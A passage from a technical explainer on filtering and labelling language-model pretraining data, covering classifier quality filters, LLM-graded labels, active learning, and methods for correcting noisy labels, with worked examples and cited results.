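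Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. The exception was OpenWebMath, where accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

They then measured each model's loss on the trusted set behind its filter. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, this loss fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. It should have kept falling if stricter filtering selected text more like the trusted set. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the models trained with the strictest filters predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool, but did better on the benchmark.

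For a model that has learned the filtered text perfectly, the loss on the trusted set splits into two parts:

$$L_T = H(T) + \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, F)$$

$H(T)$ is the unpredictability of the trusted text, which no filter can change. $\mathrm{KL}(T\|F)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly the filtered distribution $F$ predicts the trusted distribution $T$. A rising loss therefore suggests that the filtered text is becoming less like the trusted text. This evidence is indirect because a 350-million-parameter model is far from perfect.

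The explanation follows from the ratio. A filter that keeps documents with $r(x) \ge \tau$ leaves the distribution

$$p_F(x) = w(x)\,p_T(x), \qquad w(x) \propto \begin{cases} 1/r(x) & \text{if } r(x) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filtered text is thus a reweighted version of the trusted text, in which trusted documents that look like ordinary web pages get no weight. A perfect model of the filtered text would give these documents zero probability and have infinite loss on them. Real models generalise, so their loss on these documents rises but stays finite.

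Documents that only just pass the threshold gain the most, because above it the weight falls as $r$ rises. Nait Saada and colleagues summarise the method as giving more weight to trusted documents that are far from the pool, which describes the cut but not the weighting above it.

They checked this explanation by dividing KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the loss on the top-scoring tenth kept falling while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. Averaging over all ten parts gives the U shape. The high-scoring parts were also closer to ARC-Easy in embedding space. Continuing to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but the same amount of training on the full set did not.

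So this implicit filtering helps when the discarded part of the trusted set is the less useful part. A comparison with CRISP supports this. CRISP is a form of importance sampling that sorts the pool into clusters of similar documents and samples from them in the trusted set's proportions. Models trained on data selected by CRISP predicted the trusted text better than models trained on data selected by the classifier filter. They also had higher ARC-Easy accuracy when ARC-Easy was the trusted set, but lower accuracy when OpenOrca was.

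This may also explain why Xie and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Across eight methods, those that brought the selected text closer to the target in word frequencies tended to give better results, with a correlation of 0.82. But their target was the text of the task itself. Matching a trusted set closely is a better aim when the set consists of what the model will have to do than when it is a large, mixed corpus that stands in for good text.

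### Training on the trusted set itself

Nait Saada and colleagues also argue that filtering can beat training directly on trusted text, even when trusted text is plentiful. Real trusted sets are too small for pretraining, so they built a large one by training a classifier on OpenOrca and keeping the top 20% of the pool. They then trained a second classifier with this large set as its positive examples and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the large set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%.

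The gain is substantial, but the experiment does not quite test the claim, because the "high-quality set" is web text that was loosely filtered but not curated. The result shows that a strict selection from the web can beat a loose one, which the earlier experiments had already suggested. It does not show whether filtered web text would beat an equally large supply of carefully written instructions or textbooks. Because the models were small, it is also unclear whether strict filtering still helps at much larger training budgets.

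### Length, style and exam questions

Document length can affect the ratio, even though curators don't intend to select for it. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Changing the lengths of the trusted examples did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when they also chose pool examples of matching length, so that length no longer helped to separate the two sets. The KnowledgePile classifier did not have this bias.

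In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how style affects classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to change only the presentation and keep the information. Three widely used classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two classifiers' averages rose by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the documents went from a score of 2 or lower to one that would pass the usual threshold of 3.

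These classifiers learned from a language model's grades rather than from a trusted corpus, so the result applies to DCLM's filter only by analogy. Some of the increase may also be justified, because rewriting can remove menus and broken sentences that make a page harder to learn from. Even so, someone who wants to get unwanted text past a filter now needs only a rewriting prompt.

The form of the trusted text could also explain the benchmark gains. DCLM's positive examples are mostly instructions and answers to questions, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, and benchmarks also consist of questions. If copies of test questions are in the pool, a filter that gives high scores to question-and-answer text will concentrate them. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models,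 reports a small test. The DCLM classifier placed all 25 questions sampled from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, among the top 5% of documents. A filter that keeps only the top 5% would make any such question that has leaked into the pool 20 times as common in the training data.

Leaked test questions do not seem to explain DCLM's results. Li and colleagues searched their filtered data for MMLU questions that appeared with at least one answer option, removed the matching text and trained a new model. The new model scored 52.7 on MMLU, up from 51.8. After the same procedure for HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, the score went from 77.9 to 78.4. The search would have missed reworded questions, so those may still have affected the results.

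### A test of quality

People often speak of a classifier's score as a document's quality. Nait Saada and colleagues propose a way to check whether it deserves the name. Call one dataset clean and another dirty, and train one model on each, with the same number of examples. The clean dataset is better "data-conditioned" if its model predicts dirty text at least as well as the model trained on dirty text does:

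$$L(\theta_{\text{clean}}, D_{\text{dirty}}) \le L(\theta_{\text{dirty}}, D_{\text{dirty}})$$

With perfect training and unlimited data, a model would learn to predict dirty text best by training on dirty text. But real training is imperfect, and clean text can make the underlying patterns easier to learn, just as someone may learn to read bad handwriting sooner by starting with print.

The idea works when the low-quality text is artificial. Nait Saada and colleagues randomly shuffled the tokens within some ordinary documents to create datasets with different shares of scrambled documents. When tested on one of these datasets, models trained on a less scrambled dataset usually did better than models trained on the test dataset itself. The main exception was the model trained on the dataset with no scrambled documents. The pattern changed little in fits to models of 125 million to 1.3 billion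 parameters.

Classifier scores did not behave this way when Nait Saada and colleagues divided the pool into bands by score, using OpenOrca as the trusted set. Training on a higher band did not reliably help models predict lower ones. Models trained on middle bands even predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle bands may be more diverse.

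They conclude that the score measures alignment with benchmarks rather than general quality. That follows only if we accept their definition of quality, and a curator might reasonably want text that teaches science even if it doesn't help a model predict forum spam. Still, the test undermines the idea that a classifier places all text on a single scale from bad to good.

### Filtering without trusted text

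If the benefit comes mostly from removing bad pages, a filter with no trusted set might achieve much of it. Such filters provide a control for the whole approach. Li and colleagues included three of them (PageRank, semantic deduplication and AskLLM) in a comparison of 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on selections from the same corpus, which hand-written rules had already cleaned:

| Filter | What it relies on | CORE |
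|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 |
| PageRank, top 20% | links between pages | 26.1 |
| Semantic deduplication | similarity between documents | 27.1 |
| Classifier on BGE embeddings | trusted examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | a language model's judgement | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | a model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers | 29.0 |
| fastText classifier | OpenHermes-2.5 and ELI5 | 30.2 |

Neither PageRank nor semantic deduplication improved on the unfiltered data. AskLLM did, but by less than half as much as the fastText classifier. Even a classifier trained on trusted text did no better than no filter when it used BGE embeddings, which come from a neural network.

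Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, tested a simpler control that needs only a count of how often each token occurs in the pool. Well-formed text mixes very common words such as "the" with rarer ones that carry the content, and the mix is fairly stable from one document to the next. If $p(x_i)$ is the share of all tokens in the pool that are the same as token $x_i$, the filter computes two numbers for each document $d$:

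$$\mu_d = \operatorname{mean}_i \log p(x_i), \qquad \sigma_d = \operatorname{std}_i\, p(x_i)$$

It then discards documents whose values lie far from the pool's medians. Pages made up of line breaks or strange symbols have an extreme $\mu_d$, while bare lists of nouns tend to have an unusual $\sigma_d$.

Seo and colleagues applied each filter to a pool of about 6 billion tokens from Dolma, a mostly web-based corpus, kept half, and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters. They averaged scores over 20 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained without a filter scored 5.8, compared with 7.1 for a fastText classifier and 7.6 for importance resampling. A perplexity filter reached 8.2 without using trusted text, since its model was trained on the pool itself. The token-count filter reached 9.2 and took 15 minutes, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity.

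That challenges the use of trusted sets, but all the models scored close to chance and had trained on very little text. The resampling method used Wikipedia and books as its trusted set, the kind of text that did poorly in the DCLM tests, and every filter kept half the data rather than the top tenth. When filters keep that much, most of the benefit may come from removing garbage. The model trained on unfiltered data also had the best score on symbolic problems, which suggests that every filter removed some useful code or mathematics.

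Token counts also miss large differences in quality. Shuffling a document's words doesn't change $\mu_d$ or $\sigma_d$, and fluent spam passes as easily as a fluent chemistry lesson. What the filter treats as unusual also depends on the pool. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter flagged nearly all of it as noise. Once the Chinese text exceeded 20%, the filter flagged it about as often as random selection would.

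## Turning a few labels into labels for a whole corpus

A curator without a trusted corpus may have only a written rule or a few hundred labeled pages, and has to use them to label billions more. Most recent pipelines have a large language model grade a sample of pages by the rule, then train a classifier, which takes much less compute to run, to predict the grades.

### A large model grades and a small one copies

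Later projects followed the method used to build FineWeb-Edu. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl snapshot for educational value, from 0 to 5. Their prompt used an additive scale, on which a page earns points one criterion at a time, because this worked better than the other formats they tried. They also told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

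Llama is the teacher, and the student is a linear regression, a weighted sum of the numbers in a page's embedding. Penedo and colleagues fitted it to 410,000 of Llama's grades and compared its decisions with Llama's on the other 50,000. At a threshold of 3, the F1 was 82%. If precision and recall were about equal, nearly one in five of the pages the student accepted would have a Llama grade below 3.

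The threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 9%. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The educational subset raised scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on the ARC science questions.

The teacher could not have graded everything at a reasonable cost. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, report that a 4-billion-parameter model reads 50,100 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, FineWeb would take

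$$\frac{15 \times 10^{12}}{50{,}100 \times 3{,}600} \approx 83{,}000 \text{ GPU hours}$$

A 70-billion-parameter model does about 17.5 times as much arithmetic per token, so Llama would need roughly 1.5 million GPU-hours, whereas the student needed 6,000. For comparison, the more than 70 models that Penedo and colleagues trained to test their choices took about 80,000 GPU-hours in total. Grading the unfiltered DCLM pool of 240 trillion tokens with Llama would take 23 million GPU-hours, or more than two and a half years on a thousand GPUs.

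This limit depends on budget, and smaller teacher models are raising it. Idahl and colleagues ran their 4-billion-parameter model on 3,936 GPUs and labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours. They have now released labels for more than three billion documents. That is still only 1.5% as many documents as the DCLM pool contains, and their model was itself trained on labels from several larger models.

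### Errors that more grades do not remove

Later projects have used very different numbers of grades. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a Hindi model, used 320,000, and the German project *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used 500,000. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter teacher labelled 104.6 million documents to train a student with half a billion parameters. Most of that effort was probably unnecessary, since the student agreed with other annotators no better after 82 billion tokens of training than after 12 billion. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Ali, Brack and colleagues found that their students stopped improving at about 500,000 examples.

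A simple model of the grades explains why the benefit runs out. Let $h(x)$ be the grade that careful people would give to page $x$. The teacher's grade is

$$t(x) = h(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $b(x)$ is the teacher's consistent bias on pages like $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that averages zero. A student that minimises squared error learns the average grade for pages with the same features, which is $h(x) + b(x)$. More grades cancel the random error but leave the bias in place.

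A student can therefore rank texts more accurately than its teacher. Ali and colleagues compared the rankings of both with human grades in 35 languages, and the students' were slightly closer on average. They credit the students' continuous scores and the embedding model the students are built on, but the result would be the same if training had averaged out random errors in the teachers' labels.

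Several studies have found biases that a student could copy:

- **Generosity.** Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people grade 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric. Their grades averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama teacher. The pages were ones whose student scores had jumped most after rewriting in Wikipedia style, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.
- **Length.** FineWeb-Edu's documents are longer on average than FineWeb's. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, suspect that language models give long texts higher grades.
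- **Topic.** Penedo and colleagues found more pages on education and history in FineWeb-Edu, and fewer on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it predicted Wikipedia and academic text better than models trained on FineWeb, but did worse on Reddit posts and on tweets in African American English.

The topic bias partly results from applying the rubric correctly. It becomes an error when a curator takes "educational" to mean "good". Idahl and colleagues give the example of a legal analysis, which may contain careful reasoning but teach a beginner little. Their model therefore labels 18 properties separately, including reasoning, commercial bias and personal information, so that a curator can combine them as needed. Separate labels make the target clearer, but each can still reflect the teacher's bias.

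Teacher models can also leave some documents unlabelled. Idahl and colleagues found that the content filters on some commercial models blocked requests to label problematic documents, so they labelled a small number by hand. For a safety filter, the missing labels would be in the class it is meant to find. Student models can be limited by input length. The embedding model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier takes at most 512 tokens at a time, while the average document in the DCLM pool has 1,200.

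### Who checks the teacher

The 82% F1 for FineWeb-Edu measures agreement with Llama's grades, so it cannot show whether those grades are correct. The trusted information in that pipeline comes from the wording of the rubric and the benchmark results that Penedo and colleagues used to choose the threshold.

Ali and colleagues added a human check. Fifteen annotators graded 511 pages, with three grades for each page. In a pilot without a training session, some annotators misunderstood the task despite having written guidelines. After training, a majority agreed on the grade for 78.5% of the pages. The team used these grades to choose three teachers from a larger group of models. One of the three, Gemma-3-27B, was best at ranking pages but relatively poor at giving the exact grade. That is fine for a curator who keeps the top tenth of pages, but using a fixed threshold of 3 also requires accurate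 grades.

Other projects rely more on earlier models. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 pages to choose its teacher. People graded 50 of them, and the other 50 were translations from FineWeb-Edu that kept the scores of that corpus's classifier. That classifier was itself an earlier student, and its biases could influence the choice of the next teacher. Idahl and colleagues tested their model on 3,000 documents labelled by Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Its overall score of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect, measures agreement with Gemini rather than with people.

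Wang and colleagues tested candidate sets of examples by training on them. They first trained a model with a billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. For each candidate set, they continued the training for 10 billion tokens, with the set making up 30% of the mix, and measured the change in benchmark scores. Each test takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a new model on 100 billion tokens. The sets that raised scores, which included textbooks, instructions with answers, and web pages that a language model had graded highly, became positive examples for a fastText classifier.

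Models trained on the text this classifier selected from FineWeb averaged 45.9 on nine English benchmarks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for unfiltered FineWeb. The classifier also needs little compute, since it can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 processors and no GPU. The method assumes that text that helps a nearly finished model also makes a good example for a classifier. Like any method that targets benchmarks, it can miss text that is useful in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

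### Asking people about the most useful examples

Most human labels improve a classifier very little. For example, if the classifier already gives a recipe a near-zero probability of containing violence, paying someone to confirm this adds almost nothing. In active learning, people label the items for which the classifier's predictions are uncertain or likely to be wrong. The curator then retrains the classifier, uses it to choose new items, and repeats the process.

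Choosing which documents to label can, in an ideal case, greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose every document has a position between 0 and 1, and the good ones are those above some unknown threshold. With $n$ random labels, the uncertainty about the threshold shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Labelling the middle of the remaining gap halves the uncertainty each time, so it shrinks as $2^{-n}$. Ten labels chosen this way locate the threshold about as precisely as a thousand random ones. MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* give the same two rates and warn that retraining a large model after every round is expensive. People are also most likely to disagree about borderline documents, and in this example a single wrong label sends the search into the wrong half.

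OpenAI used active learning to filter the training images for DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company defined graphic violence and sexual content and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each. It then had to decide which of several hundred million unlabelled images people should look at next.

To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag nearly all violent or sexual images, then had people label the flagged images. Most were harmless, and their labels helped the classifier distinguish such images from violent or sexual ones. To find the violent or sexual images that the classifier was still missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of it, each with a different part of the labelled data held out, and noted which of these images they tended to miss. It then searched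 the pool for images that looked similar and had people label those too.

For the final run, OpenAI chose a threshold that favoured recall over precision, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule. People had judged each label in the trusted set, but the classifier and the known examples determined which images they saw. Neither search was likely to find a kind of violence that looked unlike every known example.

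### The bias that the filter added

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The second copy produced less graphic material, as intended, but it also had a stronger gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the first copy produced mostly men, and the second produced almost only men.

OpenAI measured the effect by counting words in the images' captions. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

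The correction was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. OpenAI illustrates it with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of what remains is cats. Counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal samples of both, and gave each image the weight

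$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

Each weight is a class's share of the unfiltered data divided by its share of the filtered data, the same kind of ratio that a quality classifier estimates for trusted and pool text. Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data, so their weight is 1.5. For cats the shares are 1/2 and 2/3, which gives a weight of 0.75, so each dog counts twice as much as each cat.

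OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for this step. A perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule. Because a fixed filter makes every image that passes it more common by the same factor, all the remaining images would then get the same weight, and the weights would correct nothing. A weaker classifier detects only broad categories, such as dogs, whose frequencies the weights need to restore.

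After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its behaviour on the known biased prompts also moved much closer to that of the unfiltered model. But the weights could only increase the influence of the remaining pictures of women, not restore the variety the filter had removed. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

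### From 100,000 labels to a few hundred

In 2025, Google Research used active learning to train language models to recognise unsafe advertisements. Safety policies change, and each change can require new training data, as thenote.app's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* explains in its summary of the work. joejoe1313 (2025), in a post with the same title, lists the steps:

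1. A language model labels a large pool with few or no examples to guide it.
2. Clustering finds places where items labelled positive and items labelled negative overlap.
3. Experts label items from these overlaps.
4. The team fine-tunes the model on the expert labels and repeats the search until agreement with the experts stops improving.

The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

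$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people each flag a random 5% of advertisements, they will agree on 90.5% of them, but their kappa will be 0.

Between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 ordinary ones, and the model's alignment with the experts improved by 55 to 65%. The number of labels fell by a factor of roughly 220 to 400, far less than the 10,000 in the title. The comparison also changed both the number of labels and their quality, so active learning may explain only part of the improvement. And the experts see only examples where the first model's labels conflict. If that model confidently labels a whole family of scams harmless, those labels don't conflict, and the experts may never see one of the scams.

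*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* describes an earlier Google system in which a language model reviews one advertisement from each cluster of similar ones, and the system applies the model's decision to the whole cluster. This cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than a thousand, with twice the recall of an older, non-LLM model. However, a wrong decision spreads to the whole cluster, and even a correct one mislabels some advertisements if the cluster mixes safe and unsafe ones.

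### When the negatives contain hidden positives

The negative examples are often random pages from the pool, as with DCLM's filter, and some of those pages are good. Learning from positive and unlabelled examples corrects the classifier's score to account for them.

Suppose readers search a sample of 10,000 pages for good science explanations. The sample contains 400, but they stop after finding 100. A classifier trained to separate those 100 from the other 9,900 estimates $g(x)$, the probability that readers found page $x$. If they were equally likely to find any good page, with probability $c$, then

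$$g(x) = c \cdot P(\text{good} \mid x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\text{good} \mid x) = \frac{g(x)}{c}$$

In this example $c$ is 0.25, so a page with a score of 0.2 has an 80% chance of being good. In practice the curator does not know $c$, but can estimate it by averaging the scores of found pages that were held out of training, because a page that is certainly good has a score of $c$. If many good pages are hard to recognise, this average is too low and the corrected probabilities are too high.

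The correction looks slightly different when the trusted set comes from outside the pool, as it does for DCLM's filter. If the trusted set is a random sample of all good pages, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid x) = \pi \, r(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate of good pages in the pool and $r(x)$ is the trusted-to-pool ratio from before, which was 20 for the physics problem and 2 for the cooking page. The base rate cannot be above 5%, because the physics problem's probability would then exceed 1. At a base rate of 5%, the cooking page has a 10% chance of being good, although its raw score was 0.67.

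Neither formula changes the ranking, so a filter that keeps the top tenth would select the same pages. The correction matters when the probability itself has to be accurate, for example when a safety filter should remove every page with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

The correction assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives, which they rarely are. Readers find the obvious examples first, and instructions with answers are not a random sample of good web pages. If a kind of good page never appears in the trusted set, its ratio and corrected probability are both zero.

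As a more practical remedy, Wang and colleagues used their first classifier to relabel the examples they had assumed to be negative, then trained a second classifier on the new labels. The benchmark average rose from 44.8 to 45.9, but almost half of the gain came from one of the nine benchmarks, a test of everyday knowledge. A third round lowered the average to 45.7. They concluded that the choice of starting examples matters more than repeated relabeling.

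### Combining weak rules

A curator may also have several crude rules, each right more often than not, and no labels to test them with. One rule might favour pages from university websites, another pages with long sentences, and a third pages that cite sources. The curator can estimate how accurate each rule is from how often the rules agree with one another.

Let rule $i$ vote $\lambda_i = +1$ for a good page and $-1$ for a bad one, and let $y$ be the true answer, also $+1$ or $-1$. Define $a_i$ as the average of $\lambda_i y$, so that a rule with accuracy $q_i$ has $a_i = 2q_i - 1$. If the rules make their mistakes independently and are equally accurate on good and bad pages, the average product of two votes is $E[\lambda_i \lambda_j] = a_i a_j$. The left side needs no labels. Three rules give three such equations, and solving them for the first rule gives

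$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\; E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}$$

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pages, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $a_1$ is 0.8 and the first rule is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time and the third 70%.

The best way to combine the votes is to weight each by $\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$, add them up, and add the logarithm of the prior odds that a page is good. The weights here are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If the first rule votes for a page and the other two vote against it, the votes almost cancel. With even prior odds, the page has a 49% chance of being good, but a simple majority vote would reject it.

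This calculation uses no human labels, so its results are reliable only if the rules make mistakes independently. Suppose the first rule is still 90% accurate, but the second and third are copies of each other and only 70% accurate. Because the copies always agree, the formula gives them an estimated accuracy of 100% and the first rule 66%. Even a small set of trusted labels would reveal the error.

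Real quality classifiers may well share mistakes in this way. The three that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested all use the same embedding model, and all three scored Wikipedia-style text higher. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated judges.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler combination, keeping only the pages that several classifiers accepted. The benchmark average rose from 45.9 to 46.3. Scores on school science rose by nearly 3 points, but the score on everyday physical tasks fell by 2.5 points, leaving it lower than with unfiltered FineWeb. Requiring agreement also makes the filter stricter, so the gain may come from keeping less text rather than from better labels.

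## Wrong labels, shifted data and what a small test set can show

Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 documents, 1,000 of them harmful. A filter flags 90% of the harmful documents and 1% of the harmless ones. The curator doesn't know the number of harmful documents or either of the filter's rates, and has to estimate them from a small trusted set.

Developers often test a filter on equal numbers of both classes. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless documents, this one flags 450 harmful and 5 harmless, for a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.94. In the pool, it flags 900 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, so precision falls to 8.3% and F1 to 0.15. Both scores fall because the pool has 999 harmless documents for every harmful one, which makes false alarms outnumber correct flags by about 11 to 1.

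How much this matters depends on what the curator does with the flagged documents. Deleting them removes only 1% of the harmless text. But if the curator uses them as examples of harmful text to train a better classifier, 92% of those examples are mislabeled.

### Random and systematic errors

A classifier can learn a good ranking from bad labels if the errors are random. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that document $x$ is harmful. If the filter's mistakes have nothing to do with a document's content beyond its class, then

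$$P(\text{flagged} \mid x) = 0.9\,\eta(x) + 0.01\,(1-\eta(x)) = 0.01 + 0.89\,\eta(x)$$

This rises with $\eta(x)$, so with enough examples, a classifier trained on the flags would rank the documents correctly, although its probabilities would be wrong.

Even random label errors can do damage that a test on data similar to the training set misses. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) pretrained image models with up to 30% of the labels corrupted. With 5% wrong labels, the models did slightly better on new tasks with images like those in training, but worse on images that differed from them.

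Systematic labeling errors depend on the content being labeled. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, while it fell by 0.12 points under the crowd's. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

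Agreement scores do not reveal such a bias. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller could reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 with the crowd, which most researchers would call excellent, and its labels could still give anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

### Correcting the training with a table of error rates

If a curator knows how often each class receives each label, training can allow for the errors. For the filter in the example, the table is:

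| True class | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Harmless | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, estimate this table from trusted items, in a method they call gold loss correction:

1. Train a classifier on the untrusted labels as they are.
2. Run it on the trusted documents. Its average predictions for the truly harmful ones fill the first row of the table, and its average predictions for the harmless ones fill the second.
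3. Train a new classifier on everything. For untrusted documents, pass its prediction through the table before comparing it with the label. For trusted documents, compare the two directly.

If $A_i$ is the set of trusted documents whose true class is $i$, and $\tilde y$ is an untrusted label, the second step computes

$$\hat C_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x \in A_i} \hat p(\tilde y = j \mid x)$$

Suppose the new classifier gives a document a 50% chance of being harmful. The table converts this to a $0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 45.5\%$ chance of a "harmful" label, and training compares that probability with the label. Because the conversion accounts for the usual labeling mistakes, training doesn't push the classifier to imitate them.

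Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels of existing datasets on purpose, a technique that researchers have also used on token filters. They tried eleven strengths of corruption, from none to total, and left between 5% and 25% of the labels trusted. The averages below are error rates in percent:

| Task | Trusted labels only | All labels, uncorrected | All labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
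| Film reviews | 28.5 | 35.0 | 22.0 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 35.6 | 38.3 | 23.3 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 25.3 | 41.5 | 18.4 |
| Small photographs, ten classes | 29.4 | 42.6 | 6.9 |

These averages overstate how much the method would help most curators, because they include far worse corruption than most would face. In some of the film-review runs, for instance, every positive label was switched to negative and every negative label to positive, which is easy to correct with a table estimated from trusted reviews.

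A more realistic test used labels from a weak image classifier that was right 40% of the time. The correction lowered the error only from 28.3% to 26.9% when 500 of the 50,000 photographs had trusted labels, but from 25.9% to 19.2% when 5,000 did.

The table also assumes that all documents in a class are equally likely to be mislabeled. Haiku's treatment of "you" violates this assumption. When Yue and Vance applied the standard correction for average error rates, the false rise grew from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. To make up for random errors, the correction enlarges every difference in the labels, including those caused by the bias.

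A small trusted set may contain no examples of a rare class. A random set of 500 documents from the example pool has a 61% chance of containing no harmful documents, which would leave the first row of the table empty. The curator would then have to find harmful documents another way, such as by keyword, and the filter may catch those more easily than the harmful documents in the pool as a whole.

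### Looking for wrong labels without trusted ones

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, look for likely errors using only the labels themselves and a model's predictions. The procedure splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has seen the labels it is checking. For each class $j$ it then sets a threshold, the average probability that the models give to class $j$ among the items labelled $j$:

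$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_{\tilde y=j}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\tilde y=j}} \hat p(\tilde y = j \mid x)$$

An item with a label other than $j$ counts as a probable error if its predicted probability for class $j$ reaches $t_j$. If several classes reach their thresholds, the method picks the most probable one. The thresholds adjust for models that tend to assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others.

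In the example, suppose the filter's mistakes are random and the models correctly predict the probability of a flag, which is 90% for a harmful document and 1% for a harmless one. The threshold is the average prediction among flagged documents, which is only 8% because most of them are harmless. A harmful document that the filter missed still gets a prediction of 90%, well above the threshold.

If the false alarms are mostly chemistry lectures, the models learn to flag chemistry lectures, and their predictions match the wrong labels. Confident learning, like gold loss correction, assumes that errors depend only on the true class. It finds labels that look inconsistent with the rest, so it misses a consistent bias like this one.

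Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, tested the method on three Russian collections:

| Collection | Items | Flagged | F1 before removal | F1 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 3.75% | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Acceptable and unacceptable sentences | 8,524 | 18.4% | 0.664 | 0.626 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 2,337 | 35.5% | 0.644 | 0.658 |

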